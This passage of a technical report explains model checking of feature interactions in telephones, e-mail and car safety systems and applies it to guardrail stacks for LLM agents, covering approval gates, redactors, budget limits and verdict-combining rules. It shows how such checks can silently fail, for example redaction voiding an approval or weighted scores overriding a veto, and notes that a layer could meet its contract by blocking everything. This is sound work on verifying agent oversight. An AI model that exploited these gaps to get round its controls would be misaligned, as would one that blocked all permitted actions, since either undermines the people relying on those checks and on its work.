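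For the sleeping controller, the property is G (request → F busy). The automaton for its negation has two states. In the initial state it can read anything, and at any request it may move to the accepting state, where it can remain only as long as the controller is not busy. An accepted run therefore contains a request after which the controller is never busy again. The controller with sleep has such a run. Classen and colleagues print the trace NuSMV returns for the CTL version of this property. In the first state, the controller is idle, there is no request, and `sleep` is off. In the second, there is a request and `sleep` is on. The third repeats the second, so the run can stay there forever.

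### Searching sets of states

An explicit search takes time proportional to the number of states, so state explosion slows it directly. NuSMV instead represents a set of states as a Boolean formula that is true for members of the set and false for everything else. In the approval example, three bits can encode the position, two the text and two the record, so a set of states is a function of seven bits. The steps between states are a function of fourteen bits, seven for the current state and seven for the next. NuSMV stores these functions as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that store repeated parts of a formula only once.

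The search then works on whole sets. To find out whether a run can reach a violation, the algorithm that Classen and colleagues describe starts from the violating states and works backwards. In each round it adds every state that has a step into the current set. Among the ten states of the first order, the set for p_A grows like this:

- {8}
- {8, 6}
- {8, 6, 3}
- {8, 6, 3, 1}
- {8, 6, 3, 1, 0}

Another round adds no states, so this set is a fixpoint, meaning the operation leaves it unchanged. It contains the initial state, so p_A fails. The fourth round added the initial state, and the shortest counterexample also has length four.

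To find a run that never ends, the algorithm removes states instead of adding them. It starts with the seven states in which the message is neither sent nor stopped, and in each round it removes those with no step to a state still in the set. The first round removes 6 and 7, and the second removes 3 and 5. States 0, 1 and 2 remain. State 0 can step to 1 or 2, and each of those can step to itself, so a run from the start can go on forever. Each algorithm only adds states or only removes them, and there are finitely many states, so both must stop.

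Representing sets of states as formulas is unnecessary for a system with ten states. It helps when a very large set has a compact formula, which depends partly on the order in which the software arranges the variables. *CTL Model Checking for Software Product Lines in NuSMV* (Classen, 2010) reports lift benchmarks in which NuSMV's automatic ordering worked well up to six floors, but at eight floors the tool could spend more time reordering variables than checking the property. Classen computed fixed orders instead.

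### Checking every selection of features at once

Composing and checking each combination separately takes 2ⁿ checks for n optional features. Classen and colleagues therefore also offer a "lifted" composition, which gives each feature a true-or-false variable that can start at either value and never changes afterwards. The feature's changes apply only if its variable is true. One model then contains every selection of features, and a modified NuSMV reports which selections violate the property. For the controller, it reports that the property about requests fails with the sleep feature and holds without it.

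Some properties make sense only for some selections of features. Reporting that p_A fails in a system without an approval gate would be pointless. Classen and colleagues let the engineer put a condition in front of a property, so that p_A applies only to systems that contain A.

*Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (Dimovski, 2018) uses a related representation in which each step carries a condition on the features. Its example is a family of eight drinks machines. The property that a machine always eventually returns to its starting state fails for the four machines that let a customer cancel a purchase and holds for the other four. All eight satisfy the weaker property AG EF start, which means that a return to the starting state is possible from every state.

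Classen tested the lifted approach on Plath and Ryan's elevator model, which he extended from five features to nine, giving 512 possible feature selections. With only the original five, he reproduced the interactions that Plath and Ryan had reported, which is decent evidence that the composition program is correct. With all nine, a single check was on average 130 times faster than 512 separate ones. Four properties with speed-ups above 250 account for much of that average. For more typical properties, the single check was about ten times faster, and for one property in a six-floor building it took about three times as long as the separate checks.

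A lifted model covers every selection of features but only one order in which they act. If a developer lifts A and R with R acting first, the tool checks all four selections and correctly reports that p_A holds in every selection that includes A, and p_R in every selection that includes R. The four-step counterexample appears only in a second lifted model, where A acts first.

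## What model checkers found in telephone, e-mail and car features

The approval and redaction example has only ten states, so a careful reader could find the interaction without a tool. Researchers have run the same kind of search on larger systems since the 1990s. They started with telephone services because telephone companies sold features in bundles and had already collected a list of combinations that caused problems.

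### Telephones and lifts in SMV and SPIN

Plath and Ryan tried their feature construct on a telephone system as well as on the five-feature lift whose interactions Classen later reproduced. Felty and Namjoshi raise two objections to this approach. First, the engineer has to describe each feature twice, once as a state machine and once as a set of properties, and then check that the two descriptions agree. Second, a state machine is one particular implementation, so an interaction found in it may not occur in another implementation of the same features. The second objection matters a great deal to a standards body, but much less to a developer about to ship one particular system.

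Muffy Calder and Alice Miller did a similar analysis with SPIN in papers published in 2001 and 2006. They modelled a basic call service with several features, wrote LTL properties, and checked the features in pairs. They soon ran into state explosion, so they removed detail from the model and used scripts to run the many separate checks.

### Ten features from a written standard

Felty and Namjoshi worked from the standards of Telcordia (formerly Bellcore), which describe in English what each telephone feature should do. They translated ten features into 45 temporal properties, 16 of them for call waiting. Their tool, FIX, passes these properties to the model checker COSPAN. About 50 axioms describe the telephone switch, and many of them distinguish the 13 ways it can respond to a call: two announcements, five tones, four kinds of ring, forwarding and connection.

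They first checked properties against the axioms alone, where any contradiction had to come from a mistake in the properties or the axioms. For each pair of features, FIX then tested every property of one against every property of the other. It reported 75 conflicting pairs of properties across 27 of the 45 pairs of features. Anonymous call rejection, which turns away callers who hide their number, conflicted with eight of the nine other features, while distinctive ringing for chosen callers conflicted with none.

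The figure of 75 overstates the number of separate problems. Eight of the conflicts are between anonymous call rejection and call forwarding on a busy line, and they come down to two disagreements:

- If the caller hides the number, rejection requires a recorded refusal. Forwarding requires the switch to forward the call, or to play a busy tone if the call has already been forwarded more than five times or another call is being forwarded.
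- If the caller shows the number, rejection requires the call to end in ringing or a busy tone, but forwarding sends it elsewhere.

The second disagreement arises because the description of call rejection states what normally happens to an acceptable call but omits forwarding, so it is hardly a fault in either feature. The standards settle both cases by giving rejection precedence if the number is hidden and forwarding precedence if it is not. Felty and Namjoshi could express this as one extra constraint that disables the feature with lower precedence in each case.

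The 18 comparisons for this pair took 20 minutes on a server of the time. At that rate, all 821 comparisons would take about 15 hours, although FIX skips the conflict test when two properties can never be active together. Felty and Namjoshi give the total as a few hours. They don't say how long they spent writing and correcting the axioms, which probably took longer.

The FIX paper reports that the tool found most of the interactions listed in the standards and some new ones, but does not give the number it missed or the number that were new. FIX considered only two features at a time, in a network of three telephones, so it could not find an interaction that needs a third feature or a fourth telephone.

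### E-mail, with a list to compare against

The e-mail suite allows a better test. Robert Hall had analysed its features by hand before anyone checked them automatically, so a tool's results can be compared with a list made independently of the tool. Apel and colleagues later included the suite among the ten systems in which they recovered three quarters of the known interactions.

This is the only one of these studies with a clear success rate, and the rate is respectable for specifications that each describe a single feature. But it only measures how well the method recovers interactions that people had already noticed, and developers most need help with the interactions missing from that list.

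### Car features that each exist to prevent harm

Most telephone features are conveniences, so a failure usually means a lost or misdirected call. Juarez Dominguez (2012), in *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features*, studied software that can brake, steer or accelerate a car without a request from the driver. Her seven features were:

- cruise control, which commands the throttle
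- collision avoidance and reversing assistance, which command the brakes
- lane guide, which steers the car back into its lane
- park assist, parking space centering and emergency vehicle avoidance (which pulls the car over to let an ambulance pass), each of which commands throttle, brakes and steering

Separate suppliers or teams usually develop such features, and the car maker may receive only a description of their inputs and outputs. During visits to General Motors, Juarez Dominguez saw engineers look for interactions by meeting to list the scenarios they thought would be dangerous, but such a list might not be complete. The standard engineering method of tracing the effects of a component's failure doesn't help either, because no component fails in these cases.

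#### Conflict through shared actuators

Writing a property for each pair of features would have the same weakness as the engineers' list, because someone would have to think of each conflict first. In *Modelling Feature Interactions in the Automotive Domain*, Juarez-Dominguez, Day and Joyce (2008) start instead from the actuators, the parts of the car that carry out the software's requests. Two features can conflict only if they command the same actuator or different actuators that affect the same thing, such as the brakes and throttle, which both change the car's speed.

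An expert supplies the list of actuators, the groups that affect the same thing, and thresholds for how far apart two requests have to be before they count as contradictory. A program can then write the properties for every pair of features. Two typical ones are:

- Same actuator: G ¬(|brake₁ − brake₂| > 30). Features 1 and 2 never request braking forces that differ by more than 30 units.
- Conflicting actuators: G ¬(brake₁ > b ∧ throttle₂ > t). Feature 1 never requests braking above the threshold b while feature 2 requests throttle above the threshold t.

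Neither property can fail with only one of the two features installed, because a violation requires requests from both. Any violation in the combined system is therefore an interaction under the broken-property definition, and nobody has to state what either feature is for. Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues expect this approach to be manageable for an expert because a car has only 10 to 20 actuators, which rarely change between projects. They doubt that it would work for telephones, where nearly all features compete for one "actuator", the route of the call, and the possible routes are unlimited.

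The definition would cover the building in which flood control shuts off the sprinklers, if the expert had listed the sprinklers and the water supply as affecting the same thing. It would not cover the automatic reply that revealed a man's address, because no two features gave contradictory commands. Many failures in a guardrail stack also involve no contradictory commands.

Juarez-Dominguez and colleagues also define conflicts between requests made at different times. Brakes and throttle take time to respond, so a request for full throttle can conflict with a request for a little throttle a moment later. The case study covers only simultaneous requests.

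#### From Stateflow diagrams to SMV

Car engineers often design features in Stateflow, Matlab's diagram language for state machines. Juarez Dominguez wrote a program that translates a subset of Stateflow into SMV so that an engineer can trace a counterexample back to the original diagram.

Timing was a difficulty. Stateflow runs the parts of a feature one after another in a fixed order, so one feature may need three steps to process a sensor reading that another processes in one. In a car, the features run side by side. The translated model makes the faster feature hold its output until the slower one has finished before comparing their requests. Otherwise, the model checker could report a conflict between one feature's request based on the current reading and another's based on the previous one.

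#### Finding every conflict

A model checker normally stops at the first counterexample, which can suggest the wrong repair. Suppose it returns a run in which collision avoidance requests hard braking and emergency vehicle avoidance requests soft braking. Giving collision avoidance priority would fix that run, but the car would brake too gently in another run where collision avoidance requests soft braking and emergency vehicle avoidance requests firmer braking.

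Juarez Dominguez therefore built Alfie, a tool that finds successive counterexamples. After SMV returns one, Alfie describes all similar runs with an LTL formula, adds the formula to the property as a permitted exception, and runs SMV again. It stops when SMV finds nothing new. The engineer chooses what counts as similar. The coarsest setting groups all runs that end with the features in the same control states, such as "slow" or "pull over", and the finest separates runs that reach the conflict by different paths.

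For conflicts over a single actuator, the analysis covered 22 combinations of an actuator with two features that command it, or 16 different pairs of features. Four pairs had interactions, and emergency vehicle avoidance was in all of them:

| Emergency vehicle avoidance with | Actuator | Reachable states | Groups by final state (time) | Groups by path (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane guide | Steering | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1 (4 seconds) | 9 (5 minutes) |
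| Parking space centering | Steering | 8.8 × 10¹¹ | 1 (6 seconds) | 3 (22 seconds) |
| Cruise control | Throttle | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 3 (2.5 minutes) | 3 (about 80 minutes) |
| Collision avoidance | Brakes | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 1 (3 seconds) | at least 44 (158 hours, unfinished) |

In the first row, the two features request steering in opposite directions. In the last row, collision avoidance requests hard braking while emergency vehicle avoidance requests soft braking. Juarez Dominguez reports conflicts between different actuators in two further pairs, cruise control with lane guide and cruise control with collision avoidance. Such a conflict can roll the car over, for example if the throttle increases during a sharp turn.

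The number of reachable states is a poor predictor of how long the search takes. The pair with the fewest states took by far the longest, because its two features can reach the conflict in so many ways. Each new group also lengthens the formula that SMV checks. Before Juarez Dominguez split the search into parts, SMV ran out of memory after 20 counterexamples on a machine with 32 gigabytes, and even afterwards some parts failed to finish. But it took only three seconds to find that the pair conflicts at all, so a developer who only wants a yes or no can get it quickly.

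Some of the 44 groups may be impossible on a real road. The model lets the sensors report anything at any step, so an imminent collision can turn into a mild threat a moment later. Juarez Dominguez did this on purpose and leaves it to the engineer to rule out such cases. The same choice strengthens the negative results, because two features that never conflict under arbitrary sensor readings won't conflict under realistic ones either, provided the model describes the features correctly.

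The study's weak point is that Juarez Dominguez designed all seven features herself, so that she could publish them, and also chose the thresholds, a task she says belongs to domain experts. She considers the models representative of industrial ones in type and complexity, but they leave out what a feature does when a part fails. The study is good evidence that a model checker can find conflicts among safety features of this size without a hand-written property for each pair, but it doesn't show how often the cars on sale have such conflicts.

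### What made these studies possible

Telephone and car features suit model checking unusually well. A telephone call follows a protocol with a limited number of steps and outcomes. Published standards specify what each feature should do, so writing the properties mostly means translating the standards, though the 50 axioms show that this still leaves gaps to fill. A car leaves the factory with a fixed set of features, one copy of each, and actuators whose possible settings the engineers know in advance.

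The car features are also deterministic, which means that in a given state the same input always produces the same response. Only the inputs are uncertain, and a model checker handles those by trying every value. An agent's budget limit or approval gate works in much the same way, but a short list of rules can't describe a neural filter.

Even under these conditions, experts had to choose the properties, the axioms or the thresholds, and the telephone and car studies covered around ten features or fewer. Real products can have far more. The DMS-100, a commercial telephone switch, offered over 800 features, which makes about 320,000 pairs. At 20 minutes a pair, FIX would have needed some 12 years to check them on a single machine. Millet, Day and Joyce (2018), two of whom had worked on the actuator definition, reduce the number of combinations to check by using experts' knowledge of a system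 to deduce which features will not interact.

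## State explosion and the methods that reduce it

As a guardrail stack gets larger, the number of states in a single model grows, which is called "state explosion". The number of models to check also grows, because developers can install different selections of features and arrange them in different orders. A method that reduces one of these numbers may not reduce the other.

### The arithmetic for eight features

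Suppose a stack has eight features, each with four local states, such as idle, checking, waiting and finished. Together the features have 4⁸ = 65,536 possible combinations of states. Each combination could in principle occur with every state of the base system, so a base system with five states gives up to 327,680 states, but a system may not reach all of its possible states. Runs of the approval and redaction example reached only ten of 54 possible combinations.

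Eight features also allow 2⁸ = 256 selections, and the full set has 8! = 40,320 orders. The table gives the total number of local states across all the models in each case, and each total must be multiplied by the number of states in the base system.

| What to check | Number of models | Combinations of local states, all models together |
|---|---|---|
| All eight features in one order | 1 | 65,536 |
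| Every selection, in one fixed order | 256 | 390,625 |
| All eight features in every order | 40,320 | about 2.6 billion |
| Every pair, in one fixed order | 28 | 448 |
| Every group of three, in one fixed order | 56 | 3,584 |

The models for all 256 selections together are only about six times as large as the model of the full stack, because most selections leave out several features and so have much smaller models. Checking different orders takes far more computation because each order needs a full-sized model. A developer who ships one stack in one order only needs the first row. The other rows matter more when a company publishes a framework or when users can switch features on and off.

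An ordinary computer can easily search a few hundred thousand states. The number usually explodes because of data. If each of the eight features also kept a counter from 0 to 50, it would have 204 local states, and the stack would have about 3 × 10¹⁸ combinations. A program that visited a billion combinations per second would take about 95 years to visit them all.

### Reducing a single model

NuSMV's symbolic representation, which stores sets of states as formulas, gives exact answers and can save a great deal of work. With two bits for each feature's local state, the set "no feature is in its fourth state" has 6,561 members, but its binary decision diagram needs only 16 decision nodes, two per feature. Some sets have no diagram small enough to fit in memory, and the order of the variables can greatly affect a diagram's size. For example, the approval property compares the text sent with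 the text approved. If each text were a 16-bit code, a diagram that alternates between the bits of the two codes would need 48 nodes. A diagram that tests all the bits of the first code before the second would need 196,605, because it has to distinguish every possible value of the first code.

Partial-order reduction helps when components act concurrently. If eight features each write one entry to their own log, the writes can happen in 40,320 orders, which pass through 256 different states but all end in the same state. If the property doesn't depend on the states in between, the model checker can follow a single order, which has nine states. SPIN uses this method. It requires the steps to be independent, meaning that either order gives the same result and neither step prevents the other. It also can't be used for properties with the "next" operator, because skipping states changes which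 state comes next.

Redacting a draft before approval leaves a different record from redacting it afterwards, so approval and redaction are not independent. Partial-order reduction therefore does not shrink the state space for the features most likely to interact. It is more useful for helper agents that run in parallel and rarely use the same data.

Symmetry reduction applies to identical components. If the eight components were identical, only the number in each local state would matter, which would leave 165 combinations instead of 65,536. This would suit a system with eight identical helper agents, but the safety features in a stack usually differ. The symmetry also disappears if one helper has a larger budget than the rest, or if the property refers to one helper in particular.

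Bounded search examines only runs up to a chosen length. The tool usually writes "there is a violation within k steps" as one large formula and passes it to a solver. This often finds short counterexamples quickly, but a result of "no violation" doesn't rule out violations in longer runs. When approval comes before redaction, a bound of three steps misses the four-step counterexample. If the repair doesn't erase the old record, a six-step counterexample remains, and a bound of five misses it.

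A bounded search can still prove that a property holds if no run is longer than the bound. Apel and colleagues used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs, and could treat a search that found no violation as a proof because their e-mail client has no loops of unknown length. An agent loop does have unknown length unless something caps it. A turn limit can do this, but the one in the Claude Agent SDK starts again when another user message is waiting.

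Dantas and colleagues estimate that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. They consider exhaustive model checking infeasible for tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where a plan may have hundreds of actions. They give no source for the 5-to-30 range, so it is best treated as a rough impression from the 38 studies in their survey.

A model's size depends on the number of distinct states, not the length of a run. In the earlier budget example, 653 sequences of responses passed through only 13 states, and an agent can wait at an approval gate forever in one state. Long plans are hard to check if each action changes something that later steps depend on. If each of 30 actions may or may not change a different file, there are about a billion combinations of changed and unchanged files. A model of the guardrail stack that ignores the files avoids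 this growth. Dantas and colleagues mention AgentProof, a tool that checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. It can do this because a developer has drawn the graph in advance, whereas most agents choose their next action as they go.

### Checking every selection in one model

Unlike these four methods, family-based checking directly addresses the number of feature selections. It turns the choice of features into variables of one model, as in the "lifted" composition that Classen and colleagues built for NuSMV. Apel and colleagues do the same for C code. Wherever a feature replaces a function, a short piece of code checks the feature's variable and calls the new or the old version. A formula describes the permitted selections, and the program runs only if the chosen values satisfy it.

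Apel and colleagues call the result a product simulator. They prove that when its variables are set to a given selection of features, the simulator behaves exactly like the program composed from those features alone. The proof adds one feature at a time and assumes that every selection compiles without type errors and that all selections use the same feature order. An unmodified model checker can then search the simulator for violations of safety properties, but the method doesn't support liveness properties.

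The e-mail client has ten features and 40 permitted combinations of them. When there was no interaction, searching the simulator once was about ten times faster than checking each combination separately. When there was an interaction, searching the simulator was usually 10 to 100 times slower than checking combinations one by one until one failed.

Apel and colleagues had not expected the second result. One reason for it is that the simulator contains the code of every feature, so it is more complex than any single selection. The other is how common the interaction is. Encryption and decryption interact in all 40 selections, so the first separate check always finds the interaction. Encryption and signature verification interact in only eight, so a random first check has a one-in-five chance of finding the interaction, and a random sequence of checks needs between four and five on average.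 The simulator took five seconds for this interaction and can be the better choice for rare ones like it. Apel and colleagues suggest checking a few selections separately early in development, when faults are common, and relying more on the simulator later. That seems sensible for guardrail stacks too, since a developer about to release one mainly wants to show that no interactions are left.

The simulator's results depend on the accuracy of the list of permitted selections. *Detection of Feature Interactions using Feature-Aware Verification*, a shorter account of the same work by Apel, Speidel and colleagues, warns that such lists often disagree with the code in real projects. If the list excludes a combination that users can switch on, the search never examines it.

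Classen and colleagues also developed a version for state machines, called a featured transition system, which attaches conditions to steps as Dimovski's drinks machines do. The search records which feature selections can reach each state, and revisits a state only if a new selection reaches it. If approval and redaction were both optional, the search would record that only selections without redaction can reach a state where a secret message has gone out. According to Apel and colleagues, Classen's group tried the method on a mine pump controller with nine features and found it much more efficient than checking each product separately.

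Like the lifted models, both versions cover only one feature order. An engineer could encode the order as another variable that stays fixed during a run, but with eight features that variable would need 40,320 values. Apel and colleagues did not try this.

### Pairs of features and what they miss

Many of the telephone and car studies checked features two at a time. For eight features, this takes 28 checks, each with 16 combinations of local states, again multiplied by the number of states in the base system. This option needs by far the least computation, but it can miss failures that require a third feature.

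Suppose a redactor removes sensitive text from messages and keeps the removed text in a store so an authorised person can restore it later. A summariser reads everything in the store, and a mailer sends each new summary to the team. The redactor's property is that removed text never leaves the system.

| Installed features | What happens to removed text |
|---|---|
| Redactor and summariser | It ends up in a summary, but nothing sends the summary |
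| Redactor and mailer | It stays in the store, and there are no summaries to send |
| Summariser and mailer | Nothing has removed any text, so the store is empty |
| All three | It ends up in a summary, and the mailer sends the summary |

A stack that contains these three features could pass all 28 pairwise checks. Each feature provides one step in the path from the message to the outside world, so the leak occurs only when all three are present.

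*Modular Verification of Open Features Using Three-Valued Model Checking* (Li, Krishnamurthi and Fisler, 2005) analyses Hall's e-mail features with the requirement that the system never decrypts an encrypted message and then sends it in the clear. Encryption alone satisfies this requirement. It is still satisfied when decryption is added, because decryption doesn't send anything, or when forwarding is added, because the message stays encrypted. With all three features, the system violates the requirement by decrypting the message and then forwarding it in plain text. Of the 16 interactions the paper reports, three involved three features, so checking pairs would have found at most 13.

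These numbers depend on how the developer divides the system into features. Apel and colleagues list a leak between encryption and forwarding as an interaction of two features, probably because users of their client should only select the encryption and decryption features together. A developer who treats the redactor and its store as one feature, and the summariser and mailer as another, would likewise find the leak shown in the table with a pairwise check.

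Checking all groups of three features adds 56 checks but would still miss a chain of four. A check of the full stack finds any chain that can occur in it, but it can miss a problem that occurs only when some features are off. For example, if an eighth feature blocks all outgoing mail, the full stack satisfies the redactor's property, but the leak appears when somebody switches the blocker off. A developer whose users can switch features off therefore also needs a family-based check.

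### Checking each feature once

Modular checking searches each feature separately and stores the conditions the rest of the system must meet for that feature's properties to hold. When the features are composed, a tool checks only these conditions, so it doesn't have to search the combined system. Li and colleagues attach a feature to the base system, verify its property there, and record which parts of the property hold at the states where other features can connect. When they add a second feature, they attach dummy states with the recorded facts to it and check that it preserves those facts.

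A feature's code doesn't mention concepts from features its developer didn't know about, which can lead a model checker to the wrong result. For example, a rule might forbid the system from ever mailing a message after successfully decrypting it. The forwarding feature contains nothing about decryption, so an ordinary model checker treats "decryption succeeded" as false everywhere and reports that forwarding obeys the rule. This is wrong, because forwarding would mail a decrypted message like any other.

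Li and colleagues therefore allow a third value, "unknown". Their tool checks the property twice, once with the unknown facts set in the property's favour and once with them set against it. The property is violated if it fails the first check and holds if it passes the second. For forwarding, the first check passes and the second fails, so the result stays unknown until someone adds the decryption feature.

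Too many unknowns would make the method useless. One of the two refinements that limit their number separates facts about the message, such as whether it is encrypted, from facts that only direct control flow within one feature. The tool can set these control facts to false in every other feature because only one feature runs at a time. Four of the 16 interactions needed this distinction. Setting control facts to false would not be safe for an agent whose input filter runs in parallel with the model.

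The second refinement handles terms whose meaning changes when a feature is added. A remailer makes a message anonymous by hiding the sender's address, but once a signing feature exists, an anonymous message must also be unsigned. The tool therefore checks each property in advance under a stricter and a looser meaning of such terms, and stores both results. In nine of the 16 interactions, a term had changed its meaning. The same would happen to "approved" in a guardrail stack. It means that a person said yes, but once a redactor is added, it must also mean that the text hasn't changed since.

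Hall had listed 26 interactions by hand, and the method found 16 of them without searching a full composition. Of the other ten, three depended on human concepts such as rudeness, three were too simple to show up at this level of detail, two needed properties that LTL can express but CTL cannot, and two needed a different kind of model. This is a good result for a compositional method, but Li and colleagues derived the properties from Hall's list, so they knew what they were looking for. They give no running times because their state machines were too small for the times to be meaningful.

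The number of searches in the advance checks can grow exponentially, because every combination of assumptions about unknown facts needs another search. *Parameterized Interfaces for Open System Verification of Product Lines*, by Blundell, Fisler and colleagues, reduces the searches for each feature from six in the older method to one. Their tool keeps the unknown facts as variables in the stored condition and fills them in when the features are composed.

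In the approval and redaction example, the stored condition for A would be that later features must send the text as recorded. The summary for R would be that the text is clean when it leaves. If R follows A, substituting R's summary into A's condition gives a clean text and a possibly secret record, so the condition fails. If A comes last, no later feature changes the text and the condition holds. Neither order requires a search. With eight features, a tool would search each feature once per property and could then test any of the 40,320 orders by substitution alone. Blundell and colleagues used this method on the e-mail suite and detected violations of all eleven requirements, with no result left unknown.

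This method allows loops within a feature but not in the connections between features. Blundell and colleagues consider this a mild restriction because many systems pass data through a sequence of features and never back, but guardrail stacks often do pass data back. A retry controller sends an action through the earlier features again, and the second repair in the approval example returns a changed draft from R to A. An engineer would have to merge the features in such a loop into a single feature before using this method.

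### Assumptions that depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a more general form of the same idea. For each component, the engineer proves that it satisfies a guarantee if the rest of the system satisfies an assumption. The engineer can chain these proofs when one component guarantees what the next one assumes. In Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's framework, published in the 1990s, designers write the assumptions by hand. Li and colleagues generate their conditions automatically because they doubt that programmers would write them.

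The chain becomes a problem if it is circular. Suppose a budget controller reserves money once the approval gate approves the payment, and the gate asks a person for approval once the money has been reserved. Both components can wait forever without violating these conditional guarantees, so it doesn't follow that the agent eventually pays.

Circular reasoning can be sound for safety properties. Suppose a redactor's output is clean as long as the agent's memory contains only clean text, and the memory contains only clean text as long as the redactor's output is clean. If the memory starts empty, and each component stays correct for one step longer than the other has been correct so far, neither can be the first to fail. This is a proof by induction on the number of steps. The proof fails if each component's behaviour in a step depends on what the other does in the same step. It also fails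 for liveness properties, because "eventually" gives no step at which the induction could begin. A tool that composes contracts for agents therefore has to track which guarantees are safety properties and which are liveness properties.

### Two proposals for composing agent safety

In a position paper from May 2026, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply contracts of this kind to LLM agents. They divide the checks by when the necessary information becomes available:

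- The user layer checks a plan against the user's intent, policies and ethical rules before the agent observes the world.
- The operational layer checks whether the current situation is one for which the agent has been certified.
- The functional layer checks the action while it happens.

In one example, a carer asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home. The user layer rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

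Each layer satisfies its guarantee with some probability, and that guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at least 97% of the time, whether or not their failures are related. This lower bound falls quickly with use. Over 20 plans, the chance that no layer fails could be as low as 40%.

Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, the formula can exceed the true probability of safety, so it is not a valid lower bound. If all three layers always fail together, 1% of the time, the system is safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 100%. Adding the probabilities for only two of the three pairs would give a valid bound. The mistake matters most when the layers share one language model and so tend to fail together, a case Bensalem and colleagues worry about.

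The approach has other acknowledged gaps. Developers can't calculate the probabilities from first principles, so they have to estimate them from recorded runs and re-estimate them whenever the model changes. Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. A layer could also satisfy its contract by blocking every action.

A more basic limitation for feature interactions is that the contracts connect layers, and a layer can contain many features. Approval and redaction would probably both belong to the user layer, since both concern policy and need no view of the outside world. Their interaction would then lie inside one contract and would show up only as a lower success rate for that layer, and only if the recorded runs had both features installed. The proposal is a reasonable way to organise evidence about robots,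 but it does not solve the problem of composing features within each layer.

AgentVerify, a 2026 preprint, groups its LTL properties into families for memory integrity, tool protocols, the use of skills, and the points where a person must be involved. According to Dantas and colleagues, it treats the language model as a component that may return anything, inside a finite state machine, and verifies the families independently before composing them. They list as a benefit that developers can update one family without verifying the whole system again, but they also rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

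Sorting properties by subject lets developers combine results about one system, but not results about systems with different features. If separate checks show that one complete system satisfies the memory properties and the approval properties, it satisfies both sets together, and developers can later add a new property and check only that one. But if the memory properties hold for an agent with a redactor, and the approval properties hold for an agent with a gate, those results don't establish that either set holds for an agent with both. In the running example, the rule against sending secrets and the rule that a person approves every message would probably belong to different families. Each holds when its own feature is the only one installed, but adding redaction after approval breaks the second rule without any change to the gate. A developer who adds a feature therefore has to check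 the old properties of every family again, or show by one of the modular methods that the new feature preserves them.

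## Guardrails that judge actions and guardrails that change them

Redaction broke the approval rule because it changed text that a person had already judged. Features that only return verdicts can't interfere with each other this way, so they are much easier to combine.

### Letting the strictest verdict win

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) ranks five verdicts from most to least permissive: admit the action, substitute a corrected value, degrade the action to a smaller version, escalate it for review, or block it. The software carries out the action in some form after any of the first three verdicts and holds it after either of the last two. If several features judge the same action, the strictest verdict applies.

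If the verdicts are numbered from 1 (admit) to 5 (block), the combined verdict is the largest number that any feature returns. The order of the features doesn't affect this maximum, and adding a feature can raise it but never lower it. An extra feature therefore never permits an action that the others would have held.

The rule is older than LLM agents, and XACML, a standard language for access rules, calls it "deny-overrides". *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) proves the same two facts for agent policies that return allow, flag, quarantine or deny. Each policy also returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the combined result takes the strictest verdict and the highest confidence. If one policy denies an action with confidence 0.3 and another allows it with confidence 0.9, the result is a denial with confidence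 0.9, which neither policy returned. The action still doesn't run, but anyone who reads the log will think the denial was more certain than it was.

The proof requires every feature to return a verdict. In the Claude Agent SDK example, an allow rule ended the evaluation before the callback ran, so the strictest-verdict rule never applied.

The proof also covers only one action in one given state. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 proposes to spend 80 and then 50. The budget limit allows the first purchase and blocks the second. If a developer adds a filter that blocks the first purchase, the agent still has 100 when it proposes the second, so the budget limit allows it. Spending stays within the budget, but "adding a feature never permits more" is not true of whole runs. Besanson excludes such effects from his analysis.

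False alarms also add up under this rule. If each of eight filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, the stack blocks up to 16% of them, or about 15% if the errors are independent.

### Weighted scores can override a veto

A developer could instead give each feature a weight, add up the weights of the features that accept an action, and run the action if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a permission check has weight 0.5, a budget limit 0.3 and a privacy filter 0.2, with a threshold of 0.7. If only the privacy filter vetoes an action, the other two add up to 0.8 and the action runs. The action also runs if only the budget limit vetoes it, because the other two add up to 0.7. Only the permission check can stop an action by itself, because the other two add up to 0.5.

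According to Besanson, a vetoed action can pass if and only if the threshold is at most W − w, where W is the total weight and w is the smallest single weight. A vetoed action reaches its highest possible score, W − w, when only the feature with the smallest weight objects. To block every vetoed action, the threshold would have to be above 0.8 in the example, or above 0.875 of the total with eight equal weights. If the features only answer yes or no, a threshold that high lets an action through only when all of them accept it, so the score adds nothing to the strictest-verdict rule.

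Intermediate verdicts complicate this. Besanson's scoring gives 1 for admit, 0.75 for substitute, 0.5 for degrade, 0.25 for escalate and 0 for block. If the privacy filter escalates an action and the other two features admit it, the total is 0.85. With a threshold of 0.82, the action would therefore proceed even though the filter had escalated it for review, and would stop only if the filter blocked it.

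Besanson also enumerated all 125 combinations of verdicts from three features, 98 of which include at least one "escalate" or "block". Across 264 settings of weights and thresholds, the worst let 48 of those 98 through. One setting that does this gives all the weight to a single feature, so the figure mostly reflects the fact that features without weight have no influence.

Scores are still useful for weak evidence. If three neural filters each give an action a slightly raised suspicion score but none blocks it, the strictest-verdict rule would let it pass. A developer could add up the scores inside one feature that returns a single verdict, and still let any hard rule block the action on its own.

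### When a rewrite invalidates a verdict

Most of Besanson's paper, published in August 2026, is about features that change actions. His example is an agent that reorders stock under three features, which he calls gates:

- The authority gate checks whether the agent may place an order of this value.
- The resource gate compares predicted cost and carbon emissions with a budget.
- The evidence gate checks the data behind the order. If the unit price is out of date, for example, it substitutes the latest price it trusts.

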